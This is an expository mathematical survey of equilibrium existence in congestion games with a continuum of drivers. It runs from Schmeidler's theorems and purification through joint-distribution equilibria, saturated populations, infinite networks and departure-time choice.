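Let I be the set of drivers, for example the points of the interval from 0 to 1. A measure μ gives the size of a set of drivers as a share of the population, so μ(I) = 1. The measure is nonatomic if every set of positive size has subsets of every smaller size. A single driver then has size zero. The set of drivers need not be an interval. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote Aumann's remark, about traders in a market, that a region of the plane would do equally well.

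Only some sets of drivers, called the measurable sets, have a size. They include all intervals and every set built from intervals by taking complements and countable unions.

The network has finitely many routes, numbered 1 to n, and for now every driver may take any of them. A pure strategy profile σ assigns a route to each driver so that, for every route r, the drivers who take r form a measurable set. The size of this set is the flow hᵣ. A mixed strategy profile gives driver i probabilities σ₁(i), …, σₙ(i) of taking the various routes. Each of these must be a measurable function of i, and the flow is

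hᵣ = ∫ σᵣ(i) dμ(i).

The flow is the average of the drivers' choices. A profile is an equilibrium if almost every driver puts positive probability only on routes that minimize that driver's cost.

### Schmeidler's two theorems

Write cᵢᵣ(σ) for the cost of route r to driver i under the profile σ. In the first theorem this cost may depend on who takes which route as well as on the totals. Restated for drivers and costs, the theorems are:

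*Theorem 1. Suppose that cᵢᵣ(σ) is weakly continuous in σ for every driver i and route r, and that for every profile σ and every two routes r and s, the drivers for whom r costs less than s form a measurable set. Then an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists.*

*Theorem 2. If, in addition, costs depend on σ only through the flow h, then an equilibrium in pure strategies exists.*

*Lipschitz games* (2011) calls the extra condition in Theorem 2 anonymity. Ordinary congestion satisfies it because the delay on a road depends on how many drivers are on it, not on who they are. Anonymity also makes equilibrium a more plausible prediction. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues observe that each commuter has to guess only the distribution of traffic, which is the same for everyone, and that daily traffic is regular enough for commuters to guess well.

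### Weak convergence and the Fan–Glicksberg theorem

The proof of Theorem 1 requires a fixed point in the set of profiles, which is infinite-dimensional. Fan and Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to such sets in 1952. Their version keeps Kakutani's conditions, except that the set may lie in any locally convex vector space, such as the space of profiles used here. The difficulty is finding a notion of convergence that makes the set of profiles compact.

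A sequence of strategy profiles need not converge driver by driver, even along a subsequence. For example, for each m we can cut the interval of drivers into 2m equal pieces and send the pieces alternately along road 1 and road 2. As m grows, the pieces get shorter and drivers keep changing roads, and no subsequence of these profiles converges for almost every driver.

Profiles σ¹, σ², … converge *weakly* to σ if, for every measurable set S of drivers and every route r, the traffic from S on r under σᵐ converges to the traffic from S on r under σ. The alternating profiles converge weakly to the profile in which every driver takes each road with probability 1/2, because in the limit half of every set S is on each road. The mixed profiles form a compact set under weak convergence, by a standard theorem on bounded sets of functions. The set of pure profiles is not compact, since the alternating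 profiles are pure and their limit is mixed, which is why the first theorem requires mixed strategies.

The best reply to σ is the set of all profiles in which almost every driver uses only their lowest-cost routes under σ. This set is nonempty because each driver can take the lowest-numbered of these routes, and the measurability condition makes this choice measurable. The set is convex because mixing two such profiles gives another.

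To check that the best-reply correspondence has a closed graph, let σᵐ converge weakly to σ, and let best replies ρᵐ to σᵐ converge weakly to ρ. Take a route r and let S be the set of drivers for whom r does not have the lowest cost under σ. Because costs are weakly continuous, each driver in S has a route with lower cost than r under σᵐ once m is large enough. Let S_N be the set of drivers in S for whom this holds for all m ≥ N. The drivers in S_N send no traffic along r under ρᵐ when m ≥ N, so by weak convergence they send none under ρ. The sets S_N increase to S as N grows, so S sends no traffic along r under ρ. Since this is true of every route, ρ is a best reply to σ, and the Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium.

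Weak continuity allows a driver's cost to depend on how much traffic comes from a particular suburb, or on all the traffic that set out earlier. It rules out a cost that depends on the share of drivers who randomise, because that share is 0 in all the alternating profiles but 1 in their weak limit.

### Schmeidler's example without a pure equilibrium

Theorem 2 fails without its extra condition. Glycopantis (2014), in *Nash Equilibria in Large Games*, discusses Schmeidler's counterexample, in which the players are the points t of the interval from 0 to 1 and each chooses a = 1 or a = −1. If f(s) is the choice of player s, player t receives the payoff

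|a − F(t)|, where F(t) is the integral of f from 0 to t.

For a traffic version, let 1 stand for road 1 and −1 for road 2, and let the drivers set out in order of their numbers. Then F(t) is the mass of drivers ahead of driver t on road 1 minus the mass ahead on road 2. Driver t's payoff is 1 − F(t) on road 1 and 1 + F(t) on road 2, so each driver prefers the road with less traffic ahead.

Suppose there were a pure equilibrium with F(t) > 0 for some t. F is continuous and F(0) = 0, so there is a last point s before t at which F is zero. F is positive between s and t, so almost all drivers in that interval take road 2. But then F falls from zero and is negative at t, which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes negative values. F is therefore zero everywhere, so exactly half of the drivers in every interval take road 1. No measurable set can contain exactly half of every interval,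 since a measurable set of positive size fills nearly all of some short intervals. There is therefore no pure equilibrium.

The game has a mixed equilibrium in which every driver takes each road with probability 1/2. F is then zero, and every driver is indifferent between the roads. This agrees with Theorem 1, which applies because F(t) is weakly continuous in the profile. Theorem 2 does not apply because the payoffs depend on more than the total traffic on each road. For example, if the first half of the drivers take road 1 and the second half take road 2, each road carries half the traffic, as it does if the halves switch roads. But the driver in the middle prefers road 2 in the first case and road 1 in the second.

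Glycopantis also studies versions with finitely many drivers. If the drivers have equal weights, assigning them alternately to the roads gives a pure equilibrium for any number of drivers. Glycopantis attributes the lack of a pure equilibrium in the continuum to infinitely many changes of road, which leave no measurable rule in the limit. Weak convergence describes this more precisely, since the alternating profiles converge weakly to a mixed profile.

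### From a mixed equilibrium to a pure one

Schmeidler proved Theorem 2 using Aumann's 1965 work on integrals of correspondences. Let G assign to each driver i a set G(i) of points in n-dimensional space. The integral of G is the set of all integrals ∫ g(i) dμ(i), where g is integrable and g(i) lies in G(i) for almost every i. When the sets G(i) are finite, have bounded size, and depend measurably on i, the integral over a nonatomic population is convex even if the sets are not, and adding to each G(i) all mixtures of its points does not enlarge the integral.

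To apply this, we represent the choice of route r by the vector eᵣ, which has 1 in position r and 0 elsewhere. Let σ be a mixed equilibrium with flow h, and let G(i) be the set of vectors for driver i's least-cost routes. Each σ(i) is a mixture of points in G(i), so h belongs to the integral of the sets of such mixtures. By Aumann's result, h also belongs to the integral of G, so some pure profile produces the same flow and uses only least-cost routes. Costs depend only on the flow, so these routes still have the least cost, and the pure profile is an equilibrium. Replacing mixed choices with pure ones in this way is called purification.

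With finitely many routes, we can purify a mixed equilibrium directly. We group the drivers by their set of best routes, which gives finitely many groups. Suppose that routes 1 and 2 are best for a group of size 0.4, whose members take route 1 with an average probability of 3/4. We assign a mass of 0.3 to route 1 and the remaining 0.1 to route 2. Once we have done the same for every group, nobody randomises and all the flows are unchanged.

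*A unifying approach to existence of Nash equilibria* (Balder, 1997) gives a general condition for purification. For almost every player, the pure profile must match the mixed profile in everything outside the player's control that affects their payoff, and in the payoff itself. In Schmeidler's example, no pure profile can meet the first requirement, which is to keep F(t) at zero for every t.

Purification still works if costs depend on the flows from finitely many fixed groups of drivers. Balder attributes this case to Rath (1992), *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*. For instance, we can group the drivers in Schmeidler's example by the minute in which they leave, and assume that each is delayed by everyone who leaves in the same minute or earlier. A pure equilibrium then exists in which half of the drivers who leave in each minute take each road.

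Schmeidler also used this case to recover Nash's theorem for finite games. He replaced each player of a finite game with an interval of small players, who have the original player's payoffs against the average choices in the other intervals. In a pure equilibrium of the large game, the share of an interval that chooses an action is the original player's probability of choosing it in a mixed equilibrium of the finite game. In the earlier example, half the patrols and half the vans took each road, so if there were only one patrol and one van, each could choose its road by tossing a fair coin.

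### A shorter proof through average choices

If costs depend only on the flow, it is easier to find the equilibrium flow first and then the drivers' choices. The flow is a list of n numbers, so Kakutani's theorem is enough. Rath found a direct proof of this kind, and *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) gives a short version that also draws on work by Mas-Colell. In Milchtaich's model, each player chooses a single action and receives less as more people choose it. The proof also works when the cost of a route depends on the flows of all routes, and we give it in that form.

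Let Δ be the set of all flows h with hᵣ ≥ 0 and total 1. The cost cᵢᵣ(h) must be continuous in h for every driver i, and measurable in i for every h. Let BR(i, h) be the set of vectors eᵣ for which route r is cheapest for driver i at the flow h. The population's best reply is the integral

B(h) = ∫ BR(i, h) dμ(i).

The set B(h) contains every flow that could result if almost all drivers chose a cheapest route with the costs held fixed at h. This extends the map B of the two-road example to drivers who may all differ. We need B(h) to be nonempty and convex for every h, and B to have a closed graph.

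*B(h) is nonempty.* Let every driver take the lowest-numbered of their minimum-cost routes. This choice is measurable in i because the costs are, so the resulting flow belongs to B(h).

*B(h) is convex.* Let σ and τ be two pure profiles that use only cheapest routes at h, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1. We need a third such profile whose flow is λ times the flow of σ plus 1 − λ times the flow of τ. Lyapunov's theorem provides it:

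*Let ν₁, …, νₘ be finite nonatomic measures on I. Then the vectors (ν₁(S), …, νₘ(S)), for all measurable sets S, form a compact and convex set.*

For each route r, let one measure give the amount of traffic that a set S of drivers sends along r under σ, and another the amount under τ. The vector of these 2n measures is zero for the empty set and equals the total flows for I, so by convexity of its range, some set S gives λ times the total flows. Let drivers in S choose as in σ and everyone else as in τ. The flow on each route is then the required average, and every driver still takes an optimal route.

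With finitely many routes, we need only a simple case of Lyapunov's theorem. Grouping drivers by their route under σ and their route under τ gives at most n² groups. Because μ is nonatomic, we can split each group in the proportions λ and 1 − λ and let the first part follow σ and the second follow τ.

In the two-road example, where everyone is indifferent at x = 1/2, a continuum of drivers can split between the roads in any proportion, even if each driver takes only one road. A single driver can put a share of only 0 or 1 on road 1. Two drivers can produce a share of 0, 1/2 or 1, and ten drivers can produce any multiple of 1/10 from 0 to 1, but not 1/3. With a continuum, the drivers numbered below 1/3 can take road 1 and the others road 2, and changing the cutoff produces any other share.

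Suppose road 1 still has cost x, but road 2 now has cost b(i) for driver i, where b(i) = 1/2 for i between 0.3 and 0.7, and b(i) = i for everyone else. At x = 1/2, a share of 0.3 strictly prefers road 1, another 0.3 strictly prefers road 2, and the remaining 0.4 are indifferent. B(1/2) is therefore the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. It contains 1/2, so x = 1/2 is an equilibrium, in which half of the indifferent drivers take road 1.

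If b(i) = i for every driver, almost no driver is indifferent at any given x. The drivers numbered above x prefer road 1, so the only reply is 1 − x. Each driver's own choice jumps, but different drivers switch at different values of x, so the reply is continuous in x and Brouwer's theorem would be enough here.

*B has a closed graph.* Let flows hᵐ converge to h, and let replies qᵐ in B(hᵐ) converge to q. For each m there is a pure profile σᵐ with flow qᵐ that uses only cheapest routes at hᵐ. We would like to take the limit of these profiles, but individual drivers may keep changing routes, as in the alternating profiles. Milchtaich therefore uses Fatou's lemma in several dimensions, which Schmeidler proved in 1970:

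*Let g¹, g², … be integrable functions from I to n-dimensional space with nonnegative coordinates, and let their integrals converge to q. Then there is an integrable function g such that, for almost every i, g(i) is the limit of some subsequence of g¹(i), g²(i), …, and each coordinate of ∫ g(i) dμ(i) is at most the same coordinate of q.*

The subsequence may differ from driver to driver, so the lemma applies even when the profiles have no pointwise limit. We apply it to the functions σᵐ, with each route r written as the vector eᵣ. There are only n such vectors, so g(i) is one of them, and driver i chooses it in infinitely many of the profiles σᵐ. The route it represents is therefore cheapest for driver i at infinitely many of the flows hᵐ, and by continuity it is also cheapest at h.

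We still have to show that the flow of g is q. Each coordinate of the flow is at most the corresponding coordinate of q. The coordinates of the flow and of q both add up to 1, so the flow equals q. Hence q belongs to B(h), and the graph is closed.

By Kakutani's theorem, some flow h belongs to B(h), so there is a pure profile with flow h in which almost every driver takes a least-cost route at h. This profile is a pure-strategy equilibrium.

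Milchtaich's theorem also allows the measure to have atoms. A point of positive weight then represents many identical small players, and its mixed strategy gives the proportion of them choosing each action. At such a point, we replace BR(i, h) by the set of mixtures of its elements, which is already convex, and the rest of the proof is the same. If there are finitely many such points, they are the classes of the earlier Kakutani proof.

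### Different costs on every road of a network

Milchtaich's *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* (2005) applies the result to a network with one origin and one destination. The cost of road a to driver i is tᵢₐ(fₐ), where fₐ is the flow on the road, and the cost of a route is again the sum of the costs of its roads. A pure equilibrium exists if tᵢₐ(x) is continuous in x for every driver i and measurable in i for every x between 0 and 1. Milchtaich omits the proof because it resembles the one for single actions.

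Each road flow fₐ is a sum of route flows, so it is continuous in h, and so is the route cost cᵢᵣ(h) = Σ tᵢₐ(fₐ). For fixed h, every fₐ is a fixed number, so cᵢᵣ(h) is a finite sum of measurable functions of i and is therefore measurable in i. Continuity in h and measurability in i are the conditions of the proof above. Milchtaich assumes strictly increasing costs, but the existence proof does not use this assumption. It also needs no common bound on the drivers' costs, since it only compares the costs of different routes for the same driver.

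Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026), in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, let each traveller choose both a destination and a route to it. A traveller's type is the list of values the traveller assigns to the destinations, and these values may vary in any way across the population. Su, Mehr and Sastry prove that an equilibrium exists when no capacity limits bind by checking the conditions of Schmeidler's second theorem. Payoffs are continuous in the flows because delays are, the set of travellers who prefer one route to another is measurable because payoffs are continuous in the values, and each traveller's payoff depends on the others' choices only through the total flows.

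In one of their examples, nine units of travellers choose between two destinations, each reached by a single road. The travellers' values (v₁, v₂) for the two destinations are spread evenly over the square [0, 3] × [0, 3]. If x units go to the first destination, the journey there costs 6x + 33 and the journey to the second costs 4(9 − x). The first journey therefore costs D = 10x − 3 more than the second, and a traveller prefers the first destination if v₁ − v₂ exceeds D. For D between 0 and 3, the travellers who prefer it fill a triangle of area (3 − D)²/2. In equilibrium this area must equal x, which gives x = 0.5 and D = 2.

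The two roads in use cost 36 and 34, even though everyone starts from the same place. This is consistent with equilibrium because those who take the higher-cost road value its destination at least 2 more than the other. Almost nobody is indifferent, so the best reply to each x is a single number. But if two identical roads led to the second destination, everyone going there would be indifferent between them, and the best reply would again contain many flows.

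Su and colleagues also show that finitely many numbers describe any equilibrium of their model, even though an equilibrium specifies a choice for each of infinitely many travellers. These numbers are the flow on each route and the lowest cost of reaching each destination. The costs determine almost every traveller's choice of destination, and travellers with the same destination can divide among its cheapest routes in any way that produces the flows.

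### Route sets that differ from driver to driver

Suppose that driver i may use only the routes in a set Rᵢ. The existence proof requires that Rᵢ be nonempty for almost every i and that, for each route r, the drivers who may use r form a measurable set. We then define BR(i, h) by comparing only the routes in Rᵢ. Route r is a best choice for driver i if r is in Rᵢ and, for every other route s, either s is not in Rᵢ or cᵢᵣ(h) ≤ cᵢₛ(h). Each of these conditions describes a measurable set of drivers, and finite unions and intersections of measurable sets are measurable. Choosing the lowest-numbered best route is therefore still a measurable rule. The rest of the proof needs no change because Rᵢ does not depend on the flow.

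For example, suppose every vehicle has a height and every route has a lowest bridge. If height is a measurable function of i, then so is the route set, because the vehicles that can take a given route are those that fit under its lowest bridge. If heights vary continuously, the route set changes abruptly at the height of each of these bridges, so the continuity condition in Lacker and Ramanan's theorem fails when height is treated as a continuous type.

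Driver-specific route sets can also include the features of the earlier models. Drivers with different origins and destinations have different routes in Rᵢ. Trucks and cars can have separate copies of each route, so that h records the number of each and their costs can depend on both. Instead of restricting Rᵢ, we could add a prohibitive surcharge to driver i's cost on every forbidden route, as before, provided that the surcharge is measurable in i.

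More general theorems state the condition on route sets in terms of a graph, the set of all pairs (i, a) in which action a is available to player i. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players*, consider players who each have their own cost function and action set, such as the ways to spread a household's electricity use over the day. They require the graph to be measurable and derive existence from a remark in Rath's paper. Balder imposes a similar condition, and Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel (2000), in *Existence of pure equilibria in games with nonatomic space of players*, also assumes that the available strategies depend measurably on the player. With finitely many routes, the graph is measurable exactly when, for each route, the players who can use it form a measurable set.

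Without this condition there may be no feasible profile. Let V be a nonmeasurable subset of the interval, and suppose that drivers in V may use only road 1 and all others only road 2. The only possible assignment sends V along road 1, so the flow on that road would be the measure of V, which is undefined. Nonmeasurable costs can also rule out an equilibrium. Suppose both roads are open to everyone but, whatever other drivers do, drivers in V have a lower cost on road 1 and the others have a lower cost on road 2. Then no measurable profile puts almost every driver on the road with the lower cost, so there is no equilibrium.

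This is unlikely to matter in an applied model. Mathematicians use the axiom of choice to construct nonmeasurable subsets of the interval, and a rule based on heights, addresses or permits does not produce one.

### Shapley's objection to measurable profiles

In the early 1970s Shapley objected to Schmeidler that the interval has, in a mathematical sense, more nonmeasurable sets than measurable ones, so payoffs may be undefined outside equilibrium. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report this conversation and a related criticism by Dubey and Shapley. If a profile is measurable, players with nearby numbers tend to make similar choices, although in a noncooperative game they should decide independently. This is because, for every ε > 0, a measurable profile is continuous on some compact set that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the players.

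The second criticism has limited force for traffic. The numbers may be arbitrary labels, in which case drivers with nearby numbers need have nothing in common. Measurability also does not rule out any pattern of traffic. Su and colleagues prove that every division of their population among the available routes comes from some measurable pure profile, because one can cut a nonatomic population into sets of any required sizes.

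Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues respond to the objection by giving a size to every set of players. This means giving up countable additivity, the property that the size of a union of countably many disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes. Sizes must still add up for finitely many disjoint sets. They cite a result by Khan, Qiao, Rath and Sun that a space of players guarantees a Nash equilibrium in every such game exactly when its measure is countably additive.

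The following game has no equilibrium. The drivers are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and the size of a set of drivers is its long-run share, so the even numbers have size 1/2 and every finite set has size zero. This measure can be extended to all sets of drivers, but it is only finitely additive. Road 1 costs x when a share x of the drivers uses it, and road 2 costs driver k an amount 1/k. If x is positive, only finitely many drivers have 1/k ≥ x and all the others strictly prefer road 2, so x would have to be zero. If x is zero, every driver strictly prefers road 1, so x would have to be 1. Mixed strategies would not help, because almost every driver has a strict preference in either case.

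The argument fails here because the graph of the best reply is not closed. The best reply is 0 for every positive x but 1 at x = 0. If the measure were countably additive, the share of drivers whose cost on road 2 is above x would approach 1 as x shrinks to zero, since every driver has a positive cost there. The proof of Theorem 1 also used countable additivity when it concluded that S sends no traffic along r because none of the sets S_N does.

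Approximate equilibria still exist under mild conditions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a profile in which almost no player can gain more than ε by switching. In this game, one such profile has everyone on road 2. Driver k would save 1/k by moving to the empty road 1, which is less than ε for all but finitely many drivers.

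## Infinitely many routes or departure times

A driver who may leave at any moment between 7:00 and 9:00 has infinitely many choices, even with only one road. The existence proof for a population of different drivers does not cover this case, because it describes traffic by a list of n numbers, one for each route, and uses the fact that a driver who keeps changing among n routes must return to one of them infinitely often. A driver with infinitely many choices may never repeat one. There may also be no best choice, and traffic can shift towards a limit that is not one of the choices.

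Let A be the set of choices, for example all pairs of a road and a departure time. Suppose for now that A is a compact metric space, meaning a set with a notion of distance in which every sequence has a subsequence converging to a point of the set. The traffic is a probability distribution ν on A, where ν(S) is the share of drivers whose choice lies in S. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to ν if the average of every continuous function on A under these distributions converges to its average under ν. For example, if everyone leaves 1/m minutes after 8:00, the traffic converges weakly to everyone leaving at 8:00 as m grows. Because A is compact, the set of distributions on A is also compact under weak convergence.

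### Equilibrium as a joint distribution

Mas-Colell (1984), in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, reformulated the game in terms of distributions instead of measurable functions from players to actions. A driver's type is the driver's cost function c(a, ν), which is continuous in the choice a and the traffic ν. Let μ now stand for the distribution of types in the population. Carmona (2005), in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, defines an equilibrium distribution as a probability distribution τ on pairs (c, a) of a type and a choice with two properties:

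1. The types in τ have the distribution μ.
2. With probability 1, a pair (c, a) drawn from τ satisfies c(a, ν) ≤ c(a′, ν) for every a′ in A, where ν is the distribution of choices under τ.

By Mas-Colell's theorem, an equilibrium distribution exists whenever A is compact and the cost functions are continuous. For the proof, let Q be the set of all joint distributions whose marginal on types is μ. The best reply B(τ) consists of every ρ in Q that puts probability 1 on choices that minimize cost given the traffic ν that τ produces.

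Q is convex, and it is compact under weak convergence because A is compact and all members of Q have the same distribution of types. B(τ) is nonempty because a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum, and a standard selection theorem lets us choose a cost-minimizing choice for each type measurably. B(τ) is convex because a mixture of two distributions on cost-minimizing choices is also a distribution on cost-minimizing choices. This step doesn't require Lyapunov's theorem because we don't have to divide actual drivers between the choices.

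To show that B has a closed graph, let e(c, a, ν) be the amount by which c(a, ν) exceeds the lowest cost for type c at ν. Since e is continuous and never negative, ρ belongs to B(τ) exactly when the average of min(e, 1) under ρ is zero. If τᵐ converges to τ, and replies ρᵐ to τᵐ converge to ρ, then the averages for ρᵐ and τᵐ converge to the average for ρ and τ. That limit is zero because every average in the sequence is zero, so ρ belongs to B(τ). By the Fan–Glicksberg theorem, some τ belongs to B(τ).

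### What the joint distribution leaves out

An equilibrium distribution gives, loosely speaking, the share of drivers of each type who make each choice, but not which drivers make it. Suppose two roads are identical and driver i adds a personal constant i to the cost of both, so that every driver has a different type. One equilibrium distribution divides each type equally between the roads, but each type has only one driver, so no assignment of drivers to roads produces it. *On the equivalence of large individualized and distributionalized games* (Khan, Rath and colleagues, 2017) also gives a game with only two actions in which some equilibrium distributions do not come from any equilibrium that specifies each player's action.

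In the example with the personal constants, suppose the drivers numbered below 1/2 take road 1 and the others take road 2. This is a pure equilibrium with the same traffic on each road as before. Carmona proves that if there are countably many choices or countably many types, every equilibrium distribution has the same traffic as some pure equilibrium.

With countably many choices a₁, a₂, …, let Tⱼ be the set of drivers for whom aⱼ is a best choice. We need disjoint subsets of the sets Tⱼ, one for each j, whose sizes are the traffic shares ν(aⱼ). A theorem of Bollobás and Varopoulos guarantees that these exist if, for every finite group of choices, the union of their sets Tⱼ is at least as large as their total share. This condition holds because τ puts traffic on these choices only from types for which one of them is best.

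With countably many types, each type with positive mass contains a continuum of identical drivers. We can order these drivers along an interval and assign choices by position to produce any distribution on A. So if finitely many classes choose among a continuum of departure times, and costs are continuous, a pure equilibrium exists.

### A game on the interval without a pure equilibrium

*On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum of Players* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1994), a working paper published in a journal in 1997, gave counterexamples with larger sets of choices, settling questions open since Schmeidler's 1973 paper. *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* (He and Sun, 2013) constructs a game of this kind in which each player chooses an arm of a cross with at least four arms, and a position along that arm. For drivers on an interval, two arms are enough, and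 we can treat them as two roads and the position as a departure time.

The drivers are the points i of the interval from 0 to 1. Each chooses one of two roads and a departure time s between 0 and 1, and driver i would like to leave at time i. We call traffic *even* if departures are spread uniformly over time and half of the drivers who leave in any time interval take each road. Following He and Sun, let d be the Prokhorov distance between the actual traffic and even traffic. This distance is at most ε if we can turn one distribution into the other by shifting traffic by at most ε, ignoring an amount of at most ε. We count different roads as far apart, so traffic can shift between departure times but not between roads.

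If d is positive, the period splits into stretches of length d/2. Road 1 has a discount in the odd-numbered stretches, and road 2 has one in the even-numbered stretches. The discount at time s is half the time from s to the nearer end of its stretch. If d is zero, there are no discounts. Driver i's cost is |s − i| minus any discount. The costs are continuous because no discount exceeds d/8, so the discounts approach zero as d does.

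Suppose there is a pure equilibrium with d > 0. A driver who moves away from the preferred time gains at most half as much in discount as the move costs. Driver i therefore leaves at time i, on whichever road has the discount then, and the traffic alternates between the roads in stretches of length d/2. Now suppose we move half the traffic in each stretch on road 1 one stretch later, and half the traffic in each stretch on road 2 one stretch earlier. The result is even apart from at most d/4 of the traffic at the end of the period, and no traffic has moved by more than d/2. The distance d from even traffic is therefore at most d/2, which contradicts d > 0.

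Suppose instead that d = 0. Every driver then leaves at the preferred time and is indifferent between the roads. The traffic is even only if exactly half of the drivers in every interval take road 1. As in Schmeidler's example, no measurable set of drivers contains exactly half of every interval, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

Schmeidler's example requires costs that depend on who takes which road. Here costs depend only on the distribution of choices, but because drivers leave at different times, this distribution determines who took which road. An equilibrium distribution exists, with half of each type on each road. Since each type has only one driver, that driver could achieve this split only by tossing a coin.

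*Modeling infinitely many agents* (He, Sun and Sun, 2017) uses a game to identify the step that fails. Player i's best actions are i and −i, whatever the others do. If finitely many players alternate between the two, the distribution of actions approaches the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] as the number of players grows, but no pure profile on the interval of players produces this limit. The set of outcomes that pure profiles can produce is therefore not closed.

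### Populations with enough drivers of each type

One remedy is to give each type more than one driver by replacing the interval with the unit square. Every driver (i, t) has the cost function that driver i had in the game with the discounts. If drivers with t below 1/2 take road 1, the others take road 2, and each driver (i, t) leaves at time i, then the traffic is even and nobody can gain by switching.

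In 1999, Khan and Sun restored existence by using a different population, a Loeb space. Its construction relies on nonstandard analysis, which adds infinite and infinitesimal numbers to ordinary arithmetic. It starts with N drivers of weight 1/N each, where N is an infinite whole number. The size of a set of drivers is its share of the population, rounded to the nearest real number. This notion of size extends to an ordinary countably additive measure under which each driver has size zero.

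In the game with the discounts, let driver j have the cost function that belonged to i, where i is the real number nearest to j/N. Even-numbered drivers take road 1 and odd-numbered drivers take road 2. In this population, the even-numbered drivers form a measurable set that contains half of the drivers from every interval of types. Traffic is therefore split evenly between the roads, and the profile is a pure equilibrium. The alternating profiles have a pure limit in the Loeb space, although they had none on the ordinary interval.

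In *Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary*, Keisler and Sun (2009) identify the property responsible for this result. A population is saturated if, for every joint distribution τ that matches the population's distribution of types, some measurable rule assigns choices to drivers so that types and choices have joint distribution τ. Every equilibrium distribution in a saturated population is therefore the distribution of some pure equilibrium. Keisler and Sun also show that the general existence result fails in every population that is not saturated.

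The unit square is not saturated, but it was enough for the example because the cost functions there ignore t. Saturation guarantees equilibria for all measurable assignments of cost functions to drivers, which is more than the example needed. He and colleagues give the exact condition for such restricted assignments and call it nowhere equivalence. Every group of drivers of positive size must contain a subgroup that cannot be identified from cost functions alone, even after ignoring sets of size zero. In the square, the drivers with t below 1/2 form such a subgroup of the population. The interval has none, because each driver's cost function identifies the driver. He and Sun prove that the condition remains necessary even for a single fixed set of choices, as long as that set is compact and uncountable. He and colleagues concede that making many copies of each driver may not suit a model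 meant to capture individual idiosyncrasies.

Existence can also fail with only two choices if costs depend on a continuum of personal traits. Khan, Rath and colleagues give an example in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology* that is much like Schmeidler's, with the players' ages in place of the order of departure. They suggest that in traffic the trait could be a vehicle's weight. A saturated population again restores existence, and *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation* (2025) shows that nowhere equivalence remains sufficient when the traits form an arbitrary measurable space.

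### Infinite networks

The results so far assume that the set of choices is compact. *Wardrop Equilibria in an Infinite Network* (Calvert, 2000) studies a network with infinitely many roads, where one has to construct a compact set of routes.

Calvert's first counterexample is an infinite ladder lying on its side. Traffic enters at the top left corner and leaves at the bottom left. A driver goes right along the top, comes down one of the rungs and returns along the bottom. Number the rungs 0, 1, 2, … from the left, let rung n cost 4⁻ⁿ, and let the nth road along the top and the nth along the bottom each cost 4⁻ⁿ too, whatever the traffic. The route over rung n then costs

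2/3 + 4⁻ⁿ/3,

which is 1 for the first rung, 3/4 for the second and 11/16 for the third. Every route costs more than the next one, so no route can carry traffic in equilibrium, and yet one unit of traffic has to go somewhere. Calvert proves the same for congestible roads whose costs shrink fast enough along the ladder.

If everyone takes rung n and n grows, the traffic on each particular rung tends to zero, so the limit contains no traffic. Calvert fixes this by adding an ideal point at the far end of the ladder and allowing an infinite route that runs out along the top and back along the bottom. This route costs 2/3, and in equilibrium everyone takes it.

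*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) instead enlarges the set of mixed strategies by requiring their probabilities to be only finitely additive. It proves that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, without assuming compactness or continuity. A single driver on the ladder could then give probability 1 to the rungs as a whole but probability 0 to each rung, at an expected cost of 2/3. The drawback for a traffic model is that such a strategy, unlike Calvert's infinite route, does not describe a journey.

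Allowing infinite routes does not always guarantee an equilibrium. In Calvert's second counterexample, one unit of traffic passes through an endless chain of stages, and stage n offers n parallel roads with identical, increasing costs. In equilibrium the traffic must divide equally at each stage, so each road at stage n carries 1/n. No route can then carry more than 1/n for any n, so every route carries zero. The amounts on the routes therefore cannot add up to 1, and no equilibrium exists. If every stage had two identical roads instead, there would be an equilibrium in which half of the traffic takes the upper road throughout and the other half takes the lower road.

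The remedy is to treat the flow as a measure on sets of routes. Such a measure can assign zero weight to every individual route, just as a uniform distribution of departure times assigns zero weight to every individual moment. In the example, the measure assigns weight 1/n! to the set of routes that use one specified road at each of the first n stages.

Calvert gives each road a positive weight, with a finite total, and defines the distance between two routes as the total weight of the roads that belong to exactly one of them. The space of all sets of roads is then compact, because all but finitely many roads have negligible total weight, and the remaining roads have only finitely many subsets. If the road costs have a finite sum, the cost of a route is continuous in this distance, because the roads outside a large enough finite set add almost nothing to it.

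The set of routes may not be closed, so Calvert first uses a variational inequality to find an equilibrium measure on its closure. If the network has finitely many ends, every set of roads in the closure that is not itself a route from origin to destination contains such a route plus some extra roads. Every road has a positive cost, so the set costs more than the route inside it, and the equilibrium puts no traffic on it.

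The proof assumes that road costs are affine and monotone, and Calvert asks whether a version exists for other costs. The best-reply argument for equilibrium distributions provides such a version. The traffic on each road is continuous under weak convergence of the flow, so if the road costs are positive, continuous and bounded by numbers with a finite sum, the best reply satisfies the conditions of the Fan–Glicksberg theorem. Calvert's last step then removes the sets that are not routes. As in finite networks, existence does not require monotone costs.

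### Choosing when to leave

Bressan and Han (2012), in *Existence of Optima and Equilibria for Traffic Flow on Networks*, let drivers choose both a route and a departure time. Drivers belong to finitely many groups, each with its own origin, destination and costs. A driver who leaves at time t and arrives at time s has cost φ(t) + ψ(s), where φ is decreasing and ψ is increasing because drivers prefer to leave later and arrive earlier. Each road has a maximum flow, and drivers queue at its entrance, first come, first served.

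Compactness can fail in two ways. First, departure times range over the whole real line, so departures could drift to infinity. Bressan and Han assume that φ(t) + ψ(t) tends to infinity as t goes to plus or minus infinity. Travel times are bounded, because even a queue of the entire population clears in finite time. A driver who planned to leave or arrive extremely early or late would therefore do better by leaving at time 0, so all equilibrium departures and arrivals lie in some bounded interval.

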